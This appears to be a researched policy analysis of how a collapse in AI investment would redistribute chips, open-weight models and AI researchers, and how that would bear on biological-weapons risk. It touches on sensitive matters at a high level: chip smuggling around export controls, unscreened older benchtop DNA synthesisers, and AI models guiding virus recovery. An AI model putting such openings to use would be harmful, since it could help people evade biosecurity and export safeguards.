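By mid-2026 China was short of compute again. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a "compute deficit" and says that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. It is hard to trace who took over individual sites, but the renewed shortage suggests that established developers and their customers soon used much of the suitable capacity, and that the older or badly connected chips could not replace the newest ones.

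This precedent weakens the case for dispersal. Rents fell by more than half, yet Chen found few buyers and no rush of new users. The comparison is imperfect because AI investment kept growing at China's largest technology companies, which helped end the glut. After a worldwide collapse, spare compute could stay available longer.

### Selling and renting across borders

Foreign buyers would face American export controls, which became much broader on 19 November 2026. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but many of those companies rented the same chips in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered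 in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers later resales of chips and changes in their use, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A Malaysian data centre that lost its local customers and began renting to a Chinese company could therefore need a licence for chips it had owned for years.

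"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Garcia Herrero thinks this is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. But 750 H100s could provide a million chip-hours in eight weeks. The limit makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad, but does much less to stop a small group from running or adapting an existing one. The rental restriction also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it doesn't stop a criminal in Britain from renting eight chips.

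In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even a local sale of advanced chips now generally needs a licence. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. After a collapse, a bankrupt data centre in Malaysia could sell its chips to an American company more easily than to a Malaysian one. Such sales would concentrate ownership further.

The rule has already pushed compute towards America. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. An index of B300 rents fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for compute, whose chief executive would not name the buyers or sellers. Rents had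 already begun to fall in October, before the rule came out.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency used to advise that export controls did not cover computing as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. But Chatham House thinks a collapse might lead Washington to tighten chip controls to stop rivals from gaining an advantage.

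Some chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that a data centre used by China Telecom had B300s, which Nvidia may not freely sell in China.

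These cases mainly concern new chips, which manufacturers can at least trace to their first buyer. Second-hand chips may pass through several owners, and a company in bankruptcy has few staff left to check where the chips go. If a collapse made chips cheap in America while export controls kept them expensive in China, smuggling would also become more profitable.

### Cheap chips still need capable models

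Cheap chips are only as useful as the models people can run on them. Few groups can train a strong model themselves, so the rest would depend on open-weight models. A collapse would not remove models already released, but it could cut off funding for new ones.

Open-weight models are currently only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

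Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. AI companies also have unreleased models that these comparisons leave out, so 93 days probably underestimates the distance to the true frontier.

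Measuring the gap in days would be misleading after a collapse. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its files came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, even though the model had not changed. If every developer stopped releasing models, the gap would grow by a day every day while the difference in capability stayed the same.

Open-weight developers may be especially vulnerable to a loss of funding, because their models attract many users but earn little. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the site were open-weight. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability.

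Losing compute can also delay releases. After Chinese companies lost access to rented chips, Zhipu reportedly postponed its next open-weight GLM models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months, partly because American companies have made their models harder to distil. But that gap would grow while American models kept improving, whereas in a collapse both sides could slow down.

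Some developers would probably keep releasing models. Chatham House expects Chinese AI to be less exposed to a crash because some of its funding comes from the state. Amazon can pay for Ergo out of its other businesses. A cloud company with idle chips would also have a good reason to give away a model, since customers would rent the chips to run it. The creditors of a failed AI company might sell its closed models to a buyer who decided to publish them.

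If all releases had stopped in early December 2026, people with cheap chips would still have had a model about as capable as the best one sold to the public that September. They could also have improved it for particular tasks by training it further, which takes far less compute than building a model from scratch.

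## Working out where the researchers and engineers would go

A collapse would free up AI workers as well as chips. Only a small fraction of those workers have ever helped build a frontier model, and where that group went next would matter most.

### How many people would be looking for work

*Talent in, Talent out*, by Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, tracked more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025, leaving out China for lack of data. The total includes many software developers and data scientists who do not build advanced AI. In Germany, for example, these workers outnumber AI researchers and engineers by more than four to one.

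The frontier companies employ far fewer people. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Futurism's *As Mass Layoffs Loom, OpenAI Looks to Double Headcount*. Meta's main AI division had just under 3,000 after the company cut 600 AI jobs in October 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*. Epoch AI warns against comparing such figures closely, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whom a company like Google counts elsewhere.

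If OpenAI meets its target, these three will employ about 16,000 people. If half of them lost their jobs, those 8,000 would equal less than 4% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that Zeki, a firm that tracks them, counted in the United States in 2025, according to ThePrint. Many of the 8,000 would not be researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's, while research made up 12% and 7%. The mix of roles among existing staff may differ, but probably only a few thousand researchers and engineers with frontier experience would lose their jobs in a collapse.

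### Six places they could go

| Destination | What would show that people were going there |
|---|---|
| Surviving AI companies | Vacancies hold up; online profiles show moves among the same few employers |
| Start-ups | Founders from failed companies raise money and hire former colleagues |
| Other industries | Banks, carmakers and hospitals hire people who used to train models |
| Defence | Military contractors advertise more AI jobs; some people stop updating their profiles |
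| Foreign employers | Researchers' papers carry foreign addresses; visa applications rise abroad |
| Safety research | Safety organisations grow, and not just their piles of applications |

Online profiles would give the fullest picture. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched about 460 million American job records for AI-related keywords, found 1.2 million AI workers and traced their moves between employers. Researchers could repeat this after a collapse, but people often update their profiles late, and few would list a job at a secret weapons programme. Job advertisements show changes sooner. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* archives vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, though a vacancy shows only that a company wants to hire someone.

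In 2026, the best-known researchers have mostly moved between large AI companies. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). At least 11 senior people left OpenAI between April and July, and three who had run its Stargate data-centre project joined Meta, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026).

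Layoffs don't always mean that a company has too many AI specialists. In July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the unit that builds its most advanced models, according to Artvoice's *Amazon Cut Jobs In Its AGI Unit While Spending $200 Billion* (2026). Some of those laid off had worked on post-training, which improves a model after its main training run. Two months later Amazon was asking some former employees to return for AI and cloud jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cut 30,000 Jobs But Now It Wants Laid-Off AI Workers Back* (2026). But this happened during a boom, and in a collapse each job would have many more candidates.

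Remmelt worries that researchers and engineers would go to start-ups, while Doctorow hopes they would. Four senior Google figures, including Jeff Dean, have founded Discovery Loop, and the forecasting company FutureSearch expects such new laboratories to grow slowly because they want small teams and many of the people they hope to hire cannot join at once. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them. A bankrupt company could not keep paying people to stay at home, so a collapse might free them sooner. But it would also remove much of the money that start-ups need. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that many founders from the big laboratories are pursuing neglected ideas, and argues that even the best approach needs billions of dollars.

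Some people would go abroad. Pal and colleagues found that the share of American job changers who moved to another country rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. They also found that more AI specialists now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. The share of Chinese-trained specialists is falling in several countries, apparently because Beijing is persuading people to return. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017.

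Immigration rules could speed up departures from the United States. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. If thousands of people lost their jobs in the same month, many who wanted to stay would run out of time.

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2025, so even doubling the field would absorb only a small part of the laid-off researchers and engineers, and its funding might fall at the same time. Defence could take more, though jobs that need a security clearance are often closed to foreigners. Other industries would probably take the most, since almost every large company already employs programmers.

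### What happened after the dot-com boom

Technology workers in California went through a similar wave of layoffs after 2000. The Sphere Institute, a Californian research group, followed more than a million of them through payroll records. By 2003, nearly a quarter of the people who had worked in technology in 2000 had jobs in other industries. Another 28% were no longer on the state's payrolls, for example because they had moved away, become self-employed or stopped working.

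Some companies that survived the dot-com crash used the slump to hire. Google had fewer than 300 employees at the end of 2001 and more than 1,600 two years later. An AI company that came through a collapse with plenty of cash could do the same.

Skills learned in the late-1990s technology boom also went out of date quickly. The economists Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray used French records to track skilled workers who entered the technology sector during that boom. These workers started on wages about 5% higher than similar people elsewhere, but 15 years later they earned about 6% less. Hombert and Matray found that outdated skills explained the pattern better than weaker workers having joined the sector. An engineer who left AI in 2027 would likewise know less and less about current methods, so their knowledge would be most useful, and most dangerous, in the first few years.

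Patents are a more direct measure of invention than wages. Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti used a century of American patents to study the Great Depression. In the areas that the crisis hit hardest, independent inventors produced far fewer patents for many years, mostly because they could not raise money, while large firms produced more. This supports Knight Lee's expectation that big companies would hire the people who lose their jobs in a collapse. It also makes a growth in small laboratories look less likely, though inventors now could rent cheap computers by the hour, which those in the 1930s could not.

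Some people made important things on their own after the dot-com crash. Bram Cohen left a struggling start-up in 2001 and wrote BitTorrent, a program that distributes large files cheaply because everyone who downloads a file also helps send it to others. Cohen needed little more than a computer and some savings, but AI researchers need much more equipment to test their ideas.

### Whether freed researchers would find cheaper methods

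Remmelt's prediction of new, more efficient designs is plausible, because important work has been done on a small scale before. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. They trained their larger version on eight chips in three and a half days. At $1 per chip-hour, those 672 chip-hours would cost less than $700, although the researchers must also have used many hours on versions that did not work. More recently, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it does about as well on several tests because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned.

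But researchers with few chips may not be able to tell how good their ideas are. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These improvements, together with those described in other research, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A researcher with a few dozen chips might therefore invent something as good as the transformer and see only a modest improvement.

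A laid-off researcher would have far fewer chips to experiment with, even at bargain prices. Anthropic's compute, excluding what it used to serve customers, cost roughly $6 billion in the first half of 2026. That comes to more than $2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees, or about 750,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour. If the price fell to $1 after a collapse, a researcher with a $100,000 grant could buy 100,000 hours, less than a seventh as much. Many of Anthropic's hours go into large shared training runs, but its researchers also learn from those runs which ideas keep working on a larger scale.

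Large employers also keep teams together. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who work together for a long time. Even rich start-ups struggle to keep their teams. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders within a year. Top researchers told Axios that they care about access to compute as well as pay, which gives them another reason to join a surviving large company instead of a small group with second-hand chips.

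It seems more likely that freed staff would spread methods their employers had kept secret. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they train several of their largest models, such as dataset size. Algorithms improve so quickly that hiring a former employee who knew methods a year ahead of the published ones could save a small company as much as a threefold fall in rents. The company would also need to run few experiments of its own. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law would still apply, but a bankrupt company would have little money for lawsuits. Whoever bought its secrets might sue instead.

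Ordinary engineers would make less difference than they would have a few years ago. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A small group that can't hire a former Anthropic engineer can already pay for AI that writes good code, but knowledge of which training methods work is harder to buy.

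### The Soviet weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the hardest test of the fear that unemployed experts will spread dangerous technology. Many of the country's scientists knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and their incomes plummeted. State funding for science fell 75% between 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself after his employees had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia.

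For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes and found that about a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the others. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing.

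Western money seemed to help. Half the scientists in the survey had received a Western grant, and 12% of them would consider going, compared with 25% of those who had not. The grants may not have caused this difference, because scientists who already felt close to the West may have been more likely to apply for them and win them. A conference paper also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that Russian grants made no such difference. This suggests that income alone was not enough, although it could also mean that Western grants attracted a different kind of scientist.

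The survey has two more serious limits. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who had designed nuclear weapons. It also measured what scientists would consider doing, and far fewer went on to do it. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists and their families at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. But *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000) found that few weapons scientists had sold secrets by then, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen.

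A low number is only partly reassuring. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do great damage. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union secrets of the American atomic bomb in the 1940s while he was working on it. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how knowledge could also spread without anyone emigrating, because Russian institutes trained foreign specialists. In 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds.

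AI staff would be under much less pressure than these scientists. Some Soviet scientists earned $7 a month, whereas top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year. Even a laid-off engineer could probably find ordinary programming work. Much of AI staff's wealth is in shares, which a collapse might make almost worthless, but some have already sold shares. In April, current and former Anthropic employees and other shareholders sold about $4.7 billion of shares in a sale arranged by the company.

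Their knowledge is also different. A nuclear weapons designer knows how to build a weapon, whereas someone who trains language models would still need a biologist to help make a dangerous virus. Researchers have also published a great deal about AI, so a hostile government can learn much of what they know without hiring anyone. The closest equivalents to the Soviet weapons scientists are probably the few people who know a leading company's unpublished methods, or who have tested how its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

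### What a government could do quickly

The fastest response to the Soviet collapse came from the financier George Soros, who paid thousands of scientists $500 each, about a year's salary, four months after announcing the programme. The programme was fast because its eligibility rule was simple. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and promised to continue their research. The economist Ina Ganguli found in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) that the programme reached more than 28,000 people, which at $500 each comes to about $14 million.

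Ganguli compared scientists who had just enough papers to qualify with those who just missed, since the two groups should otherwise have been very similar. Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science* gives the detailed results:

- The grant more than doubled the papers a scientist published between 1994 and 2002, at a cost of about $100 per extra paper.
- It raised the share who were still in science between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about half. The effect was concentrated outside Moscow, where people had fewer other options.
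- In Moscow, it cut emigration among those who stayed in science by 32 points.
- An extra $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists raised their leaders' output by about 8%, but also made the leaders nearly six points more likely to emigrate.

The largest of these effects are uncertain because many scientists who qualified for a grant never took it. A second estimate, which compared everyone who qualified with those who did not, put the rise in output at only about 20%. The study covered basic researchers, so it shows that small grants can keep people in science, but it doesn't show whether grants prevent the sale of weapons secrets.

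Governments took longer. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. It did not begin funding projects until 1994. The United States set aside $227 million for this centre and a similar one in Ukraine between 1994 and 2001, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% of scientists agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military work.

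Nobody can say how many scientists the centres kept from selling their knowledge. GAO found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked. Most of the people the Moscow centre paid kept their jobs at weapons institutes, and the National Academies thought some might still be working on weapons part-time. A critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting those institutes had probably undone any good the centre did, while the centre's director credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch. A related American programme said it had engaged 16,770 scientists, but when GAO checked projects involving about 6,450 of them, more than half of that group did not claim any weapons experience.

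A government that wanted to copy Soros for AI would need far more money per person. One-year fellowships of $300,000 each for 5,000 people would cost $1.5 billion, about 0.2% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. Covering only the 500 people with the most sensitive knowledge would cost $150 million. This looks like much better value, since most of the others would find harmless jobs anyway. But somebody would have to list those 500 people before the companies failed and their personnel records became hard to obtain. The fellows would also need chips, which would be cheap by then. Giving foreign researchers a year instead of 60 days to find a new employer would cost even less.

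## Testing the claim for biotechnology

Cheap compute would help somebody make a dangerous virus or toxin sooner only if compute is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage sets the pace of the work. A formula that engineers use to plan computer systems shows how much this matters. If computing takes up a share s of a project's time, and that part becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

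1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose a group can suddenly afford three times as many chips. If it used to spend 80% of its time waiting for computers, it now works 2.1 times as fast. If it spent 10% of its time on computing and the rest in the laboratory, it works only 7% faster, and even unlimited free compute would make it no more than 11% faster.

### What a large biological model costs

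Evo 2 is one of the largest AI models made for biology. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, trained it on DNA from every branch of life so that it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each letter, which gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

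An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and an efficient training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, Evo 2 would have needed about 1.5 million H100-hours. The real figure was probably higher. Nvidia gives the number of chips as 2,048, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* gives the training time as "several months". Three months on that many chips comes to 4.4 million H100-hours, though some of those hours may have been used for failed runs and tests.

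| | At 40% efficiency | Three months on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| Cost at $3 an hour, roughly the rent in August 2026 | $4.5 million | $13 million |
| Cost at $1, a plausible rent after a collapse | $1.5 million | $4.4 million |
| Cost at the operating-cost floor of $0.46 | $0.7 million | $2 million |

A collapse might save someone $3–9 million on training a model the size of Evo 2. Even at today's rental prices for compute, training Evo 2 would cost only 1–3% of the $500 million that compute costs for a frontier training run.

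Most people who want such a model don't have to pay for training, because Arc has published the finished *Evo 2* files for anyone to download. The largest version needs several H100s to run. Renting four for a week costs about $2,000 at $3 an hour each and $670 at $1, so a collapse would save the user about $1,300.

### Who would notice the saving

Lower chip prices would matter most to universities. A typical research grant from America's National Institutes of Health is worth around $600,000 a year, so $3 million is five years of one such grant. If renting a chip cost $1 an hour, a few laboratories could pool their grants and train their own Evo 2. They would mostly use it for ordinary research, overseen by colleagues and safety committees. Arc didn't have to wait for a crash because it got its chips through a partnership with Nvidia.

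Cheaper compute would hardly change a well-funded company's plans. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that trained a protein model with about half as much compute as Evo 2, raised $142 million in its first round in 2024. Lower prices would matter even less to a state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and a government willing to pay for something on that scale can already afford a few thousand GPUs, if export controls let it buy them.

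The small group is the hardest case, since it might not have $3 million. But a group that could not afford to train a model before the collapse would usually do better to download one and spend its money on a laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists in the early 1990s. It tried repeatedly to make biological weapons but failed each time because it lacked skill and suitable microbes. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can now supply the missing skill.

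### Whether AI makes up for missing skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

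Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of those without AI, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and it would probably have missed a moderate effect.

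Almost everyone had expected more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. The respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish.

The trial also provides evidence about compute, although nobody designed it for that. The heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) in eight weeks, which would have cost at most a few hundred dollars at the three companies' highest prices. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded to check. The whole trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, according to METR (2026). Laboratory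 work and the people to organise it cost far more than computing.

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which novices answered biological questions 4.16 times as accurately with AI as with the internet alone. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* notes that the novices using AI still got only about 17% right.

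Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little at the bench. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only through hands-on practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think bad advice was part of the reason. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded, which is a high rate for beginners.

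Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Repeating the trial with today's models might well show a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of experience was never much protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills.

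If these critics are right, biology is more dangerous than the 2025 trial suggests, but the danger comes from better models rather than cheaper chips, because a novice needs a correct answer and asking a model for one costs very little. A collapse would only delay models that give better answers.

Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. METR considers such trials essential but much harder, partly because success is difficult to define when a team is trying to make something new. This gap is serious because experts can tell good advice from bad and probably have more use for large amounts of computing than beginners do.

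### Data, experiments and DNA orders

More compute can't make up for missing data. Arc left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data to make the model harder to misuse. Someone who wanted to model those viruses would need the data and a way to check the predictions, but comparatively little computing, because they could adapt an existing model. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, says more generally that a fairly small model with detailed biological data can do work that would take an enormous model in other fields.

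The speed of progress then depends on experiments. Researchers at Stanford and Arc used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. With ten times as much compute, they could have produced ten times as many designs, but somebody would still have had to make and test them. Better predictions could raise the success rate, but developers need results from earlier experiments to improve the predictions. OpenAI similarly contrasts biology with mathematics, where people can check an idea without building anything.

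To test a design, a laboratory also has to turn it into physical DNA. Most laboratories order it from specialised companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. A US government policy of 5 November 2026 will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to use certified suppliers, which must check their customers, screen orders and report suspicious ones, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Laboratories that break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

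Private laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, and they are the most likely to buy at reduced prices after a crash. Suppliers may still screen every customer, since large American ones have already endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

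Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site. The new policy requires a machine to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that many older ones are already in use and that the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. If biotech companies failed in large numbers, some of these machines would come up for sale, and for this field a second-hand DNA machine without screening is more worrying than a second-hand GPU.

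### The shift towards general models

Until recently, biologists designed proteins with models built only for that purpose, but OpenAI has now shown that a general model can do part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. The company's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 of the resulting proteins and found that 35, or 11%, attached. Results varied widely by target, from 18 successes for one to a single success for another, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

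A specialised model still turned GPT-6.2's shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and others helped to choose which candidates to test. The original study of RFdiffusion, an older specialised model, reported higher success rates, although OpenAI notes that these depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand. In preliminary computer tests, 44% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, compared with 28% of RFdiffusion's.

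The trend is not limited to one company. Xinming Tu, a researcher at the biology start-up Phylo, found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised models did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Some scientists suspect that general models are partly repeating their training data. General models can also help people use specialised ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design from start to finish.

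A model like Evo 2 costs so little to train that a charity or a government could keep building new versions through a slump. A frontier model costs roughly 40 to 110 times as much, and only a few companies can pay for one. The more biologists rely on these general models, the more a loss of funding for them would slow both useful and dangerous biology.

Anthropic said in 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for what may have been work on biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from foreign state laboratories, according to an enikos.gr summary of *New York Times* reporting. If so, even organisations with government money and trained staff find it worthwhile to ask an American company's model. They would lose more if the most advanced models stopped improving than they would gain from cheap GPUs.

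The same case shows how a collapse could make things worse. Anthropic could block those requests because its models run on computers it controls. Nobody monitors a user who runs an open-weight model on rented chips, and cheaper chips would make that option a little more attractive. But people who make such requests can already afford to rent chips for an evening, so they probably stay on monitored services for the better model rather than because of price. If a collapse stopped progress on frontier models while open-weight developers caught up, they would lose that reason to stay.

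Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that current chatbots had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. The experts the newspaper interviewed worried more about specialised models that learn directly from DNA. If these specialised models remain the greater danger, a fall in frontier funding would offer less protection, because people could still afford to build them.

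### The fall in biotech funding after 2021

Biotechnology recently had its own funding collapse. Investors poured money into the industry during the Covid-19 pandemic, and then interest rates rose. A widely followed fund of American biotech shares lost almost two-thirds of its value between February 2021 and May 2022. About 100 biotech companies listed on American stock exchanges in 2021, but only about 20 did in 2022. Venture capital for the industry fell by more than a third in two years.

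The biotechnology downturn left behind laboratory space, equipment and skilled workers, much as an AI collapse would. In Boston, the industry's largest centre, almost no laboratory space was empty in 2021. By 2025 more than a fifth was, partly because developers kept finishing buildings they had started during the boom. Auctioneers sold the freezers, microscopes and sequencing machines of start-ups that had closed. The trade publication Fierce Biotech counted 119 rounds of layoffs in 2022 and 187 in 2023. Total employment in American life-science research levelled off, which suggests that many of the people who lost their jobs found others in the industry.

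For about three years, skilled biologists, laboratory space and used equipment were easier to get, and these are much closer to the bottlenecks in dangerous biology than GPUs are. If left-over resources readily turned into dangerous work, some sign of it should have appeared here, but nobody seems to have documented one. This is only moderately reassuring, because governments don't systematically count risky work in private laboratories, and a secret project might go undetected for years. A single exception could also matter more than what usually happens, as with the Soviet weapons scientists.

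When a small maker of medical test kits failed, it left behind dangerous-looking material that no authority was tracking. In December 2022 a local inspector in Reedley, California, happened to notice a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and freezers full of samples, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Much of the stock had come from the failed company, and one of its creditors had moved it there. Investigators did not establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon, and the venture-capital slump did not cause the company's failure.

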